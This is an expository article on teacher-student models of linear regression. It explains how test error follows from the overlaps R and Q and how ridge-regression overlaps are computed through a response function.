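# Teacher-student models of linear regression: computing test error from the overlaps R and Q

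## Teacher, student, label noise and the high-dimensional limit

A teacher-student model is a mathematical model of learning from examples in which the theorist chooses the rule that the learner has to find. This rule, called the teacher, is a fixed formula that gives the correct output for every input. The student is a second formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it to fit examples labelled by the teacher. Physicists developed the approach around 1990, using tools they had built to study magnets and disordered materials. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes a growing body of theory that still relies on it to work out the typical behaviour of systems with very many variables. In linear regression, the simplest case, the teacher and student are both weighted sums of their inputs.

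### Why fix the answer in advance

In ordinary machine learning the correct rule is unknown, so the learner's error on new data has to be estimated, usually by counting mistakes on held-out labelled examples. This estimate has sampling error, applies to only one dataset, and mixes the learner's mistakes with mistakes in the labels. If the theorist chooses the rule, the error on new inputs is an average over a known distribution, and we can calculate it. The resulting formula shows how the error depends on the number of examples or the amount of noise. *A Realizable Learning Task which Exhibits Overfitting* (Bös, 1995) adds two practical advantages: the difficulty of the task is clearly defined, and one can compare the student directly with the teacher at any point in training.

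*Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, a textbook by Engel and Van den Broeck, gives a small example using a perceptron, a network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Its 20 inputs hold two ten-digit binary numbers, and it should output +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if the second is. The teacher does this perfectly with weights that are powers of two, positive for the first number and negative for the second. Engel and Van den Broeck trained students from random starting weights on randomly chosen examples. Because there are only 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, they could test each trained student on all of them and compute its error exactly. Averaged over 1,000 training sets, the error started at 0.5, the rate for guessing, and was already rather small after a few hundred examples.

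With 100 inputs instead of 20, there are too many cases to check them all, so calculation becomes much more attractive. The theorist knows the teacher's rule, but the training procedure uses only the labelled examples.

### The linear model

An input x is a list of d numbers. The teacher has a fixed list of d weights, w*, and its output is

y* = w*·x = w*₁x₁ + w*₂x₂ + … + w*_d x_d.

The student has weights w of its own and the output ŷ = w·x. Training uses n examples, each consisting of a random input and a label

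y = y* + ε,

where the label noise ε is a random number with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one example to the next.

Label noise can represent measurement errors or any part of the true rule that the student cannot express. Suppose the true rule depends on 120 independent inputs and the student has access to 100 of them. The other 20 add an amount to each label that is independent of the student's inputs, so they act as noise. Similarly, *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* finds that giving the teacher network more units than its student is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the training set.

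The test error E is the average of (y* − ŷ)² over new inputs from the training distribution, where y* is the noise-free teacher's output and ŷ is the student's. Comparing the student with fresh noisy labels instead would give E + σ², because the new noise is independent of everything the student has learned. If σ² = 0.25 and E = 0.1, for example, the measured error would be 0.35, and no student could remove the 0.25 due to noise. Recent work often leaves out σ². *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026), which studies students that learn a sequence of tasks from several linear teachers, measures generalization by the distance between the student's weights and the teachers'.

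The training error is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels it trained on. It is a poor guide to E because a student with as many weights as examples can usually bring its training error to zero by fitting the noise along with the rule.

Each component of x has mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps the size of the teacher's output fixed as d changes. The teacher's weight vector has squared length d, so a typical weight is of size 1. Each term w*ᵢxᵢ then has variance w*ᵢ²/d, and since the components are independent, the d variances add up to exactly 1. If the inputs had variance 1 instead, the output would have variance d. A noise variance of 0.25 would then be 2.5% of the signal variance at d = 10 but only 0.025% at d = 1,000, so comparing results between the two sizes would not mean much. With input variance 1/d, σ² is the ratio of noise variance to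 signal variance, and a student that always outputs zero has E = 1.

Papers put this factor in different places. The physicists Anders Krogh and John Hertz used inputs of ±1 and divided the weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs, which is equivalent. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), a study of which training examples to keep, uses inputs of variance 1 and no such factor, so its test error is the squared distance between the two weight vectors. With inputs of variance 1/d, that squared distance must be divided by d to give the test error. Physicists also tend to write N for the number of inputs and P for the number of examples, where statisticians would write d and n.

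### Typical behaviour and worst-case guarantees

A student's error depends on which examples it was trained on. In the worst case, all n examples have the same input, and the student learns about only one of the d directions in weight space. Theories of learning differ in how they handle such cases.

Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, the best-known worst-case approach, gives error bounds that hold for every distribution of inputs and every target rule in a given class, except possibly for a small fraction of training sets. These bounds are often far above the error that students actually make. A teacher-student calculation is less general. It fixes one distribution of inputs and one kind of teacher, and computes the error for a training set drawn at random. Engel and Van den Broeck justify the random draw by pointing out that in many practical situations an experiment determines the examples and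 nobody can design them.

How much this gains depends on the problem. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues used ideas from physics to build a rigorous theory whose bounds could be considerably tighter than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis ones in many cases. The bounds also followed the true shape of the learning curve, the graph of error against number of examples, more closely. This curve can drop suddenly, and a bound that covers every case at once tends to smooth over such drops. Haussler, Opper and colleagues placed the statistical physics and Vapnik–Chervonenkis approaches in a common framework in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*.

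In the linear model with Gaussian inputs, part of the difference disappears. Neither the inputs nor a training method such as least squares has a preferred direction, so rotating the teacher's weights leaves the average error unchanged. Teachers whose weight vectors have the same length are therefore equally hard to learn. The calculation does assume a distribution for the inputs, however. If real inputs are strongly correlated, or a few of them dominate, the answer for uncorrelated inputs may be wrong, and there is no worst-case bound on how wrong it can be.

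### Self-averaging, and why n and d grow together

A quantity is self-averaging if, when d is large, it takes nearly the same value for almost every random training set. The test error is usually self-averaging, so its average over training sets is close to the error from a typical one.

For example, the squared length of an input vector is the sum x₁² + … + x_d². Each term averages 1/d, so the sum averages 1 for any d. The terms fluctuate independently, so their fluctuations increasingly cancel as d grows. For Gaussian inputs, the standard deviation of the sum is √(2/d).

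| | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared length | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Range containing nine draws in ten | 0.39 to 1.83 | 0.93 to 1.07 |

The average is a poor estimate of any particular vector's squared length at d = 10, but at d = 1,000 one can replace the squared length by 1 and rarely be off by more than a few per cent.

The test error also varies less between training sets as d grows. With noise-free labels and half as many examples as inputs, the test error of the student with the smallest weights that fit every example averages 0.5 for any d. Its standard deviation across training sets is about 0.20 at d = 10 and 0.022 at d = 1,000. Each weight wᵢ still varies about as much at large d as at small d, and only sums over many weights become predictable.

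The results are exact only when d is infinite, but Bös reports that they normally describe systems with about 100 inputs well. Bös checked the theory with simulations of that size, averaged over 50 trials. The linear example above suggests why 100 inputs and 50 trials are enough. At d = 100, the error from a single training set is about 0.07 away from the average, and the mean over 50 training sets is off by about 0.01. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) also reports excellent agreement with simulations at moderate sizes, for students that train on a stream of fresh examples.

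In the high-dimensional limit, n and d both grow without bound while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. The ratio is held fixed because the interesting behaviour lies between the two cases where only n or only d grows. If n grows without bound while d stays at 100, the noise averages out, least squares recovers the teacher, and E goes to 0. If d grows while n stays at 100, the examples determine a vanishing share of the student's weights, and a student that began with zero weights stays near E = 1.

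The squared dot product of two random inputs averages 1/d, so the inputs are nearly perpendicular when d is large. If there were just a few examples, each would give the student information about its own direction and they would hardly interfere. But with n examples, the squared dot products between one example and the n − 1 others add up to about n/d, which is α. The interference therefore persists as d grows with α fixed. It causes much of the behavior that makes the model worth studying, including the peak in test error near α = 1, which is the simplest case of double descent.

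### How the framework developed

In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner asked how many input-output pairs a perceptron can store. According to Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, Gardner pioneered the use of methods from spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets, for this question, and later authors applied them to generalization. Random labels follow no rule, so a perceptron can't generalize from them. Teacher-student models add a teacher that supplies the rule, an idea Krogh and Hertz credit to Gardner and Bernard Derrida's *Three Unfinished Works on the Optimal Storage Capacity of Networks* (1989).

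In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1990), Györgyi and Tishby studied a student that had to infer a deterministic rule, defined by a reference perceptron, from noisy examples. Earlier studies had used randomly defined rules. They analysed the problem with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that calculates the average of a logarithm from averages of powers. They also studied whether randomness in the training itself could improve generalization.

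Both of those lines of work concerned networks at the end of training. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), replaced the threshold unit with a linear one, which made the problem simple enough to follow over the course of training. Their student trains by gradient descent on the squared error. Without noise, and starting from zero weights, its final test error is 1 − α for α below 1 and zero above. They explain the seemingly remarkable perfect generalization from a vanishing fraction of all possible inputs by geometry, since d points are enough to fix a hyperplane, or in algebraic terms, d equations determine d unknown weights. They also observed that for large systems the result does not depend on which examples are chosen, which is another way of describing self-averaging.

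The noise in that first paper disturbed the student's weights during training but left the labels correct. Two years later, Krogh and Hertz (1992) added label noise in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, where the teacher makes errors. With this noise, the test error could start to rise again after a finite training time. They showed that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, suppresses this overfitting when its strength equals the variance of the noise. These two papers are the closest precursors of the linear model used today.

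In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) studied both rules that the student can match exactly and rules that it can't, and compared the replica method with two simpler approximations. The approximations worked very well for perceptrons learning rules they could match but in general failed for rules they couldn't, so the harder replica calculation is useful mainly in the second case. Their theory also implies that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights if learning is to reduce the error by a finite amount. This is the general version of the argument for holding α fixed.

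Most of this work dealt with outputs of +1 or −1. Siegfried Bös, Wolfgang Kinzel and Manfred Opper solved the case of continuous outputs in *Generalization Ability of Perceptrons with Continuous Outputs* (1993). The output of a threshold unit depends only on the direction of its weight vector, because doubling all the weights leaves every output unchanged. In a linear unit, doubling the weights doubles the output, so a student pointing in exactly the right direction can still have a large error if its length is wrong. A theory of regression must therefore include the student's length as well as its direction.

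### Order parameters and the steps of a calculation

The student affects the test error only through two numbers, however many weights it has. The teacher-student overlap R is the average of y*ŷ over new inputs, and the student's squared length Q is the average of ŷ². For uncorrelated inputs, R = w*·w/d and Q = w·w/d.

Physicists call overlaps such as R and Q order parameters, a term from the study of phases of matter. A magnet contains a huge number of atomic spins, but for many purposes one number describes its state. This number, the magnetization, is zero when the spins point in random directions and grows as they line up. R is fairly similar, since it is near zero when the student's weights are unrelated to the teacher's. The term suits Q less well, because a long weight vector is no more ordered than a short one. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) calls its overlaps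 "slightly improperly named" order parameters. It relies on their being self-averaging, meaning that deterministic equations describe them exactly in the limit of many inputs.

The theorist first chooses a model, which specifies the distribution of the inputs, the teacher, the noise and how the student trains. They then write the test error in terms of the order parameters, which for the linear model gives E = 1 + Q − 2R. Most of the effort goes into finding the values of R and Q for a given sample ratio, noise variance and penalty on large weights. Several methods can do this, and their results should agree with one another and with a simulation at finite d. The last step is to decide which features of the answer depend on Gaussian inputs and a linear rule, and which might hold for a more complicated model, such as a neural network.

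## Writing the test error in terms of R and Q

For the linear model, the test error is E = 1 + Q − 2R. The shorter of its two derivations expands the squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs, and assumes very little about the inputs. The other treats the two outputs as correlated Gaussian variables. It assumes more, but it also works for nonlinear outputs, where expanding the square is not enough.

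### Expanding the square

Hold both weight vectors fixed and draw a new input x. The squared difference between the outputs is

(y* − ŷ)² = y*² − 2y*ŷ + ŷ².

Now average over new inputs, writing ⟨…⟩ for this average. The scaling of the teacher makes ⟨y*²⟩ equal to 1, ⟨y*ŷ⟩ is R by definition and ⟨ŷ²⟩ is Q, so

E = 1 − 2R + Q.

The product y*ŷ is a sum of terms w*ᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, and the average of this product is R. The average of xᵢxⱼ is 1/d if i = j and zero otherwise, so R = w*·w/d. Similarly, Q = w·w/d, and E is the squared distance between the two weight vectors divided by d.

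This derivation uses only the means, variances and correlations of the inputs, so inputs of ±1/√d give the same result as Gaussian ones. The formula is exact for every individual student at any d. The high-dimensional limit is needed only to predict which R and Q a student will reach. If the inputs are correlated, the formula still holds, but R and Q must be defined as averages over inputs instead of plain dot products.

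Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, define the error with a factor of ½, so their values are half those here. Bös also includes the ½, but replaces R and Q with the length of the student's weight vector, q = √Q, and the cosine of the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, r = R/√Q.

### Where the label noise goes

If one compares the student with a fresh noisy label y* + ε, the squared difference becomes

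(y* − ŷ)² + 2ε(y* − ŷ) + ε².

For independent noise, the middle term averages to zero, leaving E + σ². Pezeshki and colleagues define the error without noise in their main text and with noise in their appendix, so the appendix formula has an extra σ².

Noise in the training labels affects E only by changing the student's weights, and therefore R and Q. On the training examples, the middle term does not average to zero, because the student was fitted to their noise. If the student fits a label exactly, then ŷ = y* + ε, and the three terms are ε², −2ε² and ε², which sum to zero.

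### The outputs as a Gaussian pair

If the inputs are Gaussian, y* and ŷ are both weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, which makes them jointly Gaussian. Their variances and covariance then fix their whole joint distribution. The covariance matrix is

[[1, R], [R, Q]],

with the variances 1 and Q on the diagonal. One can build a pair with this distribution from y* and an independent standard normal number z:

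ŷ = R y* + √(Q − R²) z.

To check, the average of y*ŷ is R, and the variance of ŷ is R² + (Q − R²) = Q. The difference between the outputs is

y* − ŷ = (1 − R) y* − √(Q − R²) z.

Since y* and z are independent and have variance 1, integrating the square over both gives

E = (1 − R)² + (Q − R²) = 1 + Q − 2R.

For example, least squares reaches R = 0.5 and Q = 0.75 when there are half as many examples as input dimensions and σ² = 0.25. The test error is then E = (1 − R)² + (Q − R²) = 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

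This method replaces an average over d inputs with an average over two numbers, and it works for any measure of error that depends only on y* and ŷ. For the squared error, it gives the same answer as expanding the square but takes more work. It also gives the mean absolute error, √(2E/π), or 0.69 for the student above, which expanding the square could not.

### When the pair is Gaussian

For independent Gaussian inputs and fixed weights, the pair is exactly Gaussian at any d. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) starts from this case as the simplest.

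The condition that the weights are fixed matters in two ways. First, the student must not have trained on the input in question, since its weights would then depend on that input. Second, averaging over teachers of different lengths gives a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. The teachers in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) have random weights and therefore random lengths, so Letey and colleagues need the spread in squared length to vanish as d grows. Fixing the teacher's squared length at d avoids the problem.

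Bös and Opper's *Dynamics of Training* gets Gaussian sums without random inputs by averaging over randomly drawn teachers instead of over training sets.

If the inputs are not Gaussian, the central limit theorem usually makes the pair approximately Gaussian when d is large. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) includes a short proof, which for inputs of ±1/√d goes as follows. The characteristic function of the pair, meaning the average of exp(ik₁y* + ik₂ŷ), determines its distribution. Because the inputs are independent, this average is a product with one factor for each input:

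∏ⱼ cos[(k₁w*ⱼ + k₂wⱼ)/√d].

For small u, the logarithm of cos u is close to −u²/2. Adding up these terms gives

−½(k₁² + 2k₁k₂R + k₂²Q),

which is the logarithm of the characteristic function of a Gaussian pair with the covariance matrix above. The neglected terms are of order u⁴. Since u² is of order 1/d, all d of them together are only of order 1/d.

That last step assumes that no weight is much larger than the others. Suppose instead that the teacher uses one input, with weight √d, and the student weights that input by 0.5√d and a second input by 0.707√d. Then R = 0.5 and Q = 0.75 as before, but the student's output takes only four values, however large d is. E is still 0.75, because the first derivation doesn't rely on Gaussian outputs.

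The approximation still holds under some large changes to the inputs. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) proves a joint central limit theorem for a model that rounds its weights and inputs to a limited set of values. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), the inputs are nonlinear functions of hidden variables, so they are correlated and non-Gaussian. The outputs are still jointly Gaussian as long as the student's weights do not align too closely with the weights that generate the inputs. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) proves this under conditions that one can check for a given set of weights.

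Predictions that assume Gaussian inputs can be right even when the student's output is clearly not Gaussian. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained students on 50 examples with 30 inputs, each drawn from a distribution with two peaks. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the output was non-Gaussian, but the test error matched that for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. When they mixed some absolute error into the training loss, the test errors no longer matched. The formula for E partly explains the match under squared loss, since it needs only second moments. But R and Q must also be insensitive to the shape of the input distribution, and this seems to depend on training with squared loss.

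### The geometry of R and Q

One can split the student's weight vector into a part along the teacher and a part v at right angles to it:

w = R w* + v.

The squared length of v, divided by d, is Q − R². This can't be negative, so Q ≥ R², with equality only if the student's weights are a multiple of the teacher's.

In the plane that contains both vectors, measured in units of √d, the teacher is at (1, 0) and the student is at (R, √(Q − R²)). E is the squared distance between them, (1 − R)² + (Q − R²). The first term is the error along the teacher's direction. The second is the error from the student's component perpendicular to the teacher, which comes from noise and from interference between examples. In the example these terms are 0.25 and 0.5, so two thirds of the error comes from the perpendicular component.

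Pezeshki and colleagues plot the paths of students during training, with R on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. Students with the same error E lie on a straight line, Q = 2R + E − 1, and the error is lower towards the bottom right. However, the plot includes points below the parabola Q = R², which no student can reach. For example, at R = 1 and Q = 0 the formula gives E = −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The line for E = 0 touches the parabola only at R = Q = 1, where the student equals the teacher.

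Multiplying all the student's weights by a number c changes R to cR and Q to c²Q, so the error becomes

E(c) = 1 − 2cR + c²Q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = R/Q and a minimum error of 1 − R²/Q. This minimum is the squared sine of the angle between student and teacher, so it measures the error due to the student's direction alone. The table shows the example student at four lengths.

| c | R | Q | Shortfall (1 − R)² | Right-angle part Q − R² | E |
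|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.750 |

The best factor here is 2/3. It lowers R, which on its own would make the student worse, but the error from the right-angle part falls by more than the error from the shortfall rises. After the best rescaling, R always equals Q, so a student with Q > R is too long, and one with positive R and Q < R is too short.

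If R stays the same, a student with a smaller norm generalises better, because Q enters the formula with a positive sign. But shortening a student also lowers R, and between the last two rows of the table Q falls while the error rises. A student that points exactly at the teacher with half its length has Q = 0.25 and E = 0.25, and doubling its weights raises Q to 1 and removes the error. A student with every weight at zero has the smallest norm of all, and its error is E = 1. Pezeshki and colleagues remark, from the sign of Q, that students with a smaller norm generalise better, but they point out later that R and Q are not free parameters, so the remark is best read as describing the formula rather than as advice to keep weights small.

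### Sign outputs

Suppose that the teacher and student output only the signs of their weighted sums, and the error is the probability that they disagree. R and Q now describe the sums before the sign. Only the input's projection onto the plane of the two weight vectors matters, and for Gaussian inputs this projection is equally likely to point in any direction. The teacher's output flips across the line perpendicular to w*, and the student's across the line perpendicular to w. These lines cross at the angle θ between the weight vectors, and the outputs differ in two opposite wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the error is

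θ/π = arccos(R/√Q)/π.

*Neural Networks* uses this geometric picture. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, obtain the result by Gaussian integration. They write the cosine as the square root of R²/Q, which is right only if R is positive. If R is negative, the student points away from the teacher and its error is above one half.

In the example, R/√Q is 0.577, the angle is 54.7° and the error is 0.304. These values are the same for every row of the table because they depend only on the direction of the weights.

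The Gaussian assumption is now necessary. In the earlier example, where the teacher uses one input and the student uses two, inputs of ±1/√d make the student's sum 0.5y* + 0.707s, where y* and s are independent and each is +1 or −1. Since 0.707 is larger than 0.5, the student's sign is always the sign of s, which matches the teacher's only half the time. R, Q and E are the same as before, but the sign error is 0.5 instead of 0.304.

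The amount that noise adds to the error now depends on the student. If noise of variance σ² disturbs the teacher's sum before the sign is taken, Zhong gives the error for a student with Q = 1 as arccos(R/√(1 + σ²))/π. For other lengths, R/√Q takes the place of R. With σ² = 0.25, noise raises the error of a perfect student from 0 to 0.148, but that of the example student only from 0.304 to 0.327. The second increase is smaller because the example student already had many of the flipped labels wrong, and the flips make those answers count as correct.

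With more than two classes, the teacher and student each compute one weighted sum per class and choose the largest. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022), in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, prove that these sums are jointly Gaussian in the high-dimensional limit. The error therefore still depends only on overlaps, but R and Q become matrices. (Students with several hidden units need matrices of overlaps for much the same reason.)

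A sign also carries much less information than a real number, since it gives only an inequality that the weights must satisfy. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies outputs that are vectors of length 1. Such an output is a sign if it has one component, but with two or more components, each label fixes a direction and gives linear equations for the weights. The problem then becomes noise-free regression, except that the labels don't fix the overall scale.

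### Tanh outputs

Bös studied a case between the linear and sign outputs. The teacher's output is tanh(γh), where h = w*·x and the number γ is called the gain. At small gain this is nearly a straight line, and at large gain it is nearly a sign. The student has the same kind of output, and one can absorb its gain into its weights and write it as tanh(w·x). A perfect student then has w = γw*, so R = γ and Q = γ². The pair of weighted sums is Gaussian, and the error is a double integral:

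E = ∫Dz₁ ∫Dz₂ [tanh(γz₁) − tanh(Rz₁ + √(Q − R²) z₂)]².

Here Dz weights each value of z by the standard normal density. The second tanh contains the same combination of R, Q and two independent normal variables as in the linear case. The integral has no simple closed form, but a computer can evaluate it quickly.

Bös found that this student can overfit even though the labels contain no noise and a perfect student exists. This can happen when the student has fewer examples than inputs and trains until it fits every label exactly. Because tanh never takes the same value twice, the student must then match γh on every example. This gives the same linear equations that a linear student would solve, and their smallest-norm solution has R = γα and Q = γ²α.

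For small α the student's sums are small, and tanh(u) is close to u. Expanding the square then gives

E ≈ E₀ − 2HR + Q = E₀ − αγ(2H − γ),

where E₀ is the error with all weights at zero and H is the average of h·tanh(γh). If γ is greater than 2H, the error rises as the first examples come in. H is always below √(2/π), about 0.80, so this must happen for any gain above 1.6. Bös solved γ = 2H numerically and found the threshold at 1.3371.

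The teacher's output cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the student can reduce the test error by matching it, while the error added by the student's length grows with the square of the gain. In the linear case, the 2R term lowers the error by 2α and the Q term raises it by α. At a gain of 5, the reduction is about 7.9α and the increase is 25α. Above a gain of about 1.34, a student that fits a few examples perfectly therefore has a higher test error than one that always outputs zero.

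### A linear student of a nonlinear teacher

Now suppose that the labels are y = f(h) + ε for some nonlinear function f, while the student is still linear. R is the average of hŷ, the student's overlap with the teacher's weighted sum rather than with its output. Expanding the square gives

E = ⟨f²⟩ − 2⟨f(h)ŷ⟩ + Q.

The middle term is not a plain second moment of the inputs, so this step needs the Gaussian pair. Substituting ŷ = Rh + √(Q − R²) z, the term with z averages to zero, because z is independent of h. What remains is R⟨f(h)h⟩, and so

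E = ⟨f²⟩ − 2⟨f(h)h⟩R + Q.

Bös and Opper call the two averages G = ⟨f²⟩ and H = ⟨f(h)h⟩. Completing the square gives

E = (G − H²) + |w − Hw*|²/d.

The best linear student is therefore Hw*. It points exactly at the teacher and still has an error of G − H².

This student misses the part f(h) − Hh of the teacher, which has mean square G − H². This part is uncorrelated with h and, for Gaussian inputs, with every individual input, so no linear student can fit any of it. For a linear student, the labels act like those of a linear teacher with weights Hw* and label noise of variance G − H² + σ². The table gives some values of G − H².

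| Teacher's output f(h) | H | G | Effective noise G − H² | Noise relative to signal, (G − H²)/H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh(h) | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.027 | 0.07 |
| tanh(5h) | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.226 | 0.37 |
| sign(h) | 0.798 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.57 |
| h² | 0 | 3 | 3 | no signal |

The input completely determines this leftover, so it isn't obvious that the leftover would act like noise when a student is trained. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), which studies a related problem, notes that the leftover is in general neither Gaussian nor independent of the data the learner receives, and replaces it with independent Gaussian noise only as an approximation. For a linear student with Gaussian inputs, this works because the parts of the input perpendicular to w* are independent of h, and therefore of the leftover. The dependence is confined to one direction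 out of d, so it hardly matters when d is large.

David Brillinger showed in the early 1980s that least squares with Gaussian inputs recovers the teacher's weights up to the factor H as the number of examples grows with d fixed. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2015), in *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements*, extended this to the case where both grow together. They proved that the student's error in estimating Hw* is the same as it would be for a linear teacher with the effective noise, including when the training method penalises large weights. In their simulations with 768 inputs and a slightly noisy sign teacher, the errors for nonlinear and linear labels matched well.

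For least squares with more examples than inputs and no label noise, their result for |w − Hw*|²/d is (G − H²)/(α − 1). Adding the part that the student cannot fit gives

E = (G − H²)(1 + 1/(α − 1)).

Bös and Opper reach the same formula by a different calculation. A nonlinear teacher therefore raises E both because the student can't represent the leftover and because trying to fit it disturbs the weights. Real label noise raises E only by disturbing the weights. For the teacher tanh(5h) and α = 1.5, the error is 0.68, three times the minimum of 0.226 and not much better than the 0.84 of a student that always outputs zero.

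Letey and colleagues found the same equivalence in linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. The model's prompt contains examples of a regression task, and the model predicts the next label. Only the linear part of f helps it predict, and the rest acts as noise. For a tanh(h) teacher and label noise of 0.1, the error measured against noisy labels can't fall below about 0.127, however much data the model trains on. If H = 0, as for f(h) = h², there is no linear part to learn, so neither longer prompts nor a greater variety of training tasks changes the error.

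## Computing R and Q for least squares and ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. In the high-dimensional limit, its R and Q have exact formulas that depend on the training inputs only through the response function g(λ). Substituting these formulas into E = 1 + Q − 2R gives the test error. We can also use them to understand why the error peaks when there are about as many training examples as input dimensions, and to work out how large the penalty should be.

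### The ridge solution

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and y the list of n labels. The ridge student minimises

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix.

With more examples than input dimensions, λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, which has a single best student. With fewer examples than input dimensions, infinitely many students fit every label exactly, and letting λ shrink to zero selects the one with the shortest weight vector. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same student, because each update adds a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component orthogonal to all of them (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).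 Below, the "unpenalised student" is the student in the limit λ → 0 in both cases.

### One direction at a time

The matrix XᵀX has d orthogonal eigenvectors. For a unit eigenvector v, the eigenvalue a is the sum of (v·x)² over the training inputs x, so it measures how much those inputs vary along v. If no training input has a component along v, then a = 0.

Substituting y = Xw* + ε into the ridge solution gives the student's weight along v:

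w_v = [a/(a + λ)] w*_v + [√a/(a + λ)] ξ.

Here w*_v is the teacher's weight along v, and ξ is a combination of the label noise terms, with mean zero and variance σ². The penalty multiplies the teacher's weight by a/(a + λ), which is close to 1 in directions where the inputs vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary.

Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the eigenvectors point at random relative to the teacher, and w*_v² averages 1. The average contributions of one direction are then

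- a/(a + λ) to R,
- (a² + σ²a)/(a + λ)² to Q,
- (λ² + σ²a)/(a + λ)² to E.

R, Q and E are the averages of these expressions over the d eigenvalues. The noise drops out of R because it is as likely to push the student towards the teacher as away from it.

All three averages follow from g(λ), the average of 1/(a + λ). Its derivative g′ is minus the average of 1/(a + λ)². Since a/(a + λ) = 1 − λ/(a + λ), the overlap is

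R = 1 − λg.

Similarly, a/(a + λ)² averages g + λg′, which leads to

Q = 1 − 2λg − λ²g′ + σ²(g + λg′)

and

E = σ²g + λ(σ² − λ)g′.

The formula for E goes back to Krogh and Hertz's 1992 work on noisy labels. The name "response function" comes from physics. If a small force pulls on the weights during training, each direction behaves like a spring of stiffness a + λ, and g is the average distance the weights move per unit of force.

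### Adding one example at a time

The eigenvalues are random, but g is self-averaging, so one can calculate it without knowing the training inputs. Physicists first did this with a diagrammatic expansion and with the replica method. *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant* (Sollich, 1994) gives a simpler method, which tracks how g changes when one example is added to the training set.

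Write M = XᵀX + λI for the matrix with n examples. A new input x adds the matrix xxᵀ, whose entries are the products xᵢxⱼ. The new inverse is

(M + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹xxᵀM⁻¹/(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x),

which one can check by multiplying both sides by M + xxᵀ. The response function is the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by d. Taking the trace of both sides therefore gives

g(n + 1) = g(n) − (1/d) xᵀM⁻²x/(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x).

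The new input is independent of M, and its components are uncorrelated with variance 1/d. Hence xᵀM⁻¹x averages g, and its fluctuations are only of order 1/√d. In the same way, xᵀM⁻²x is close to −g′. One more example raises α by 1/d and changes g by (1/d)g′/(1 + g), so

∂g/∂α = g′/(1 + g).

More examples make g smaller, and so does a larger penalty. The equation gives the exchange rate between them: one example lowers g by as much as an increase of 1/[d(1 + g)] in λ. Suppose we remove the examples one by one and raise the penalty each time to keep g where it was. Because g stays fixed, so does the exchange rate, and removing all αd examples raises the penalty by α/(1 + g) in total. With no examples left, every eigenvalue is zero and g is simply 1 divided by the penalty. This means that 1/g = λ + α/(1 + g), or

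α/(1 + g) = 1/g − λ.

The argument also shows why g is self-averaging. Each step neglects a random term of order 1/d^(3/2), and αd such terms add up to at most order 1/√d. Sollich later shows that these terms mostly cancel, so g fluctuates only by order 1/d.

Multiplying out gives the quadratic λg² + (α + λ − 1)g − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is

g = [1 − α − λ + S]/(2λ), with S = √((1 − α − λ)² + 4λ).

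Differentiating the quadratic gives g′ = −g(1 + g)/S. The expressions for g and g′ are enough to compute R, Q and E for any α, λ and σ². For example, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 give S = 1.031, g = 2.562 and R = 0.360.

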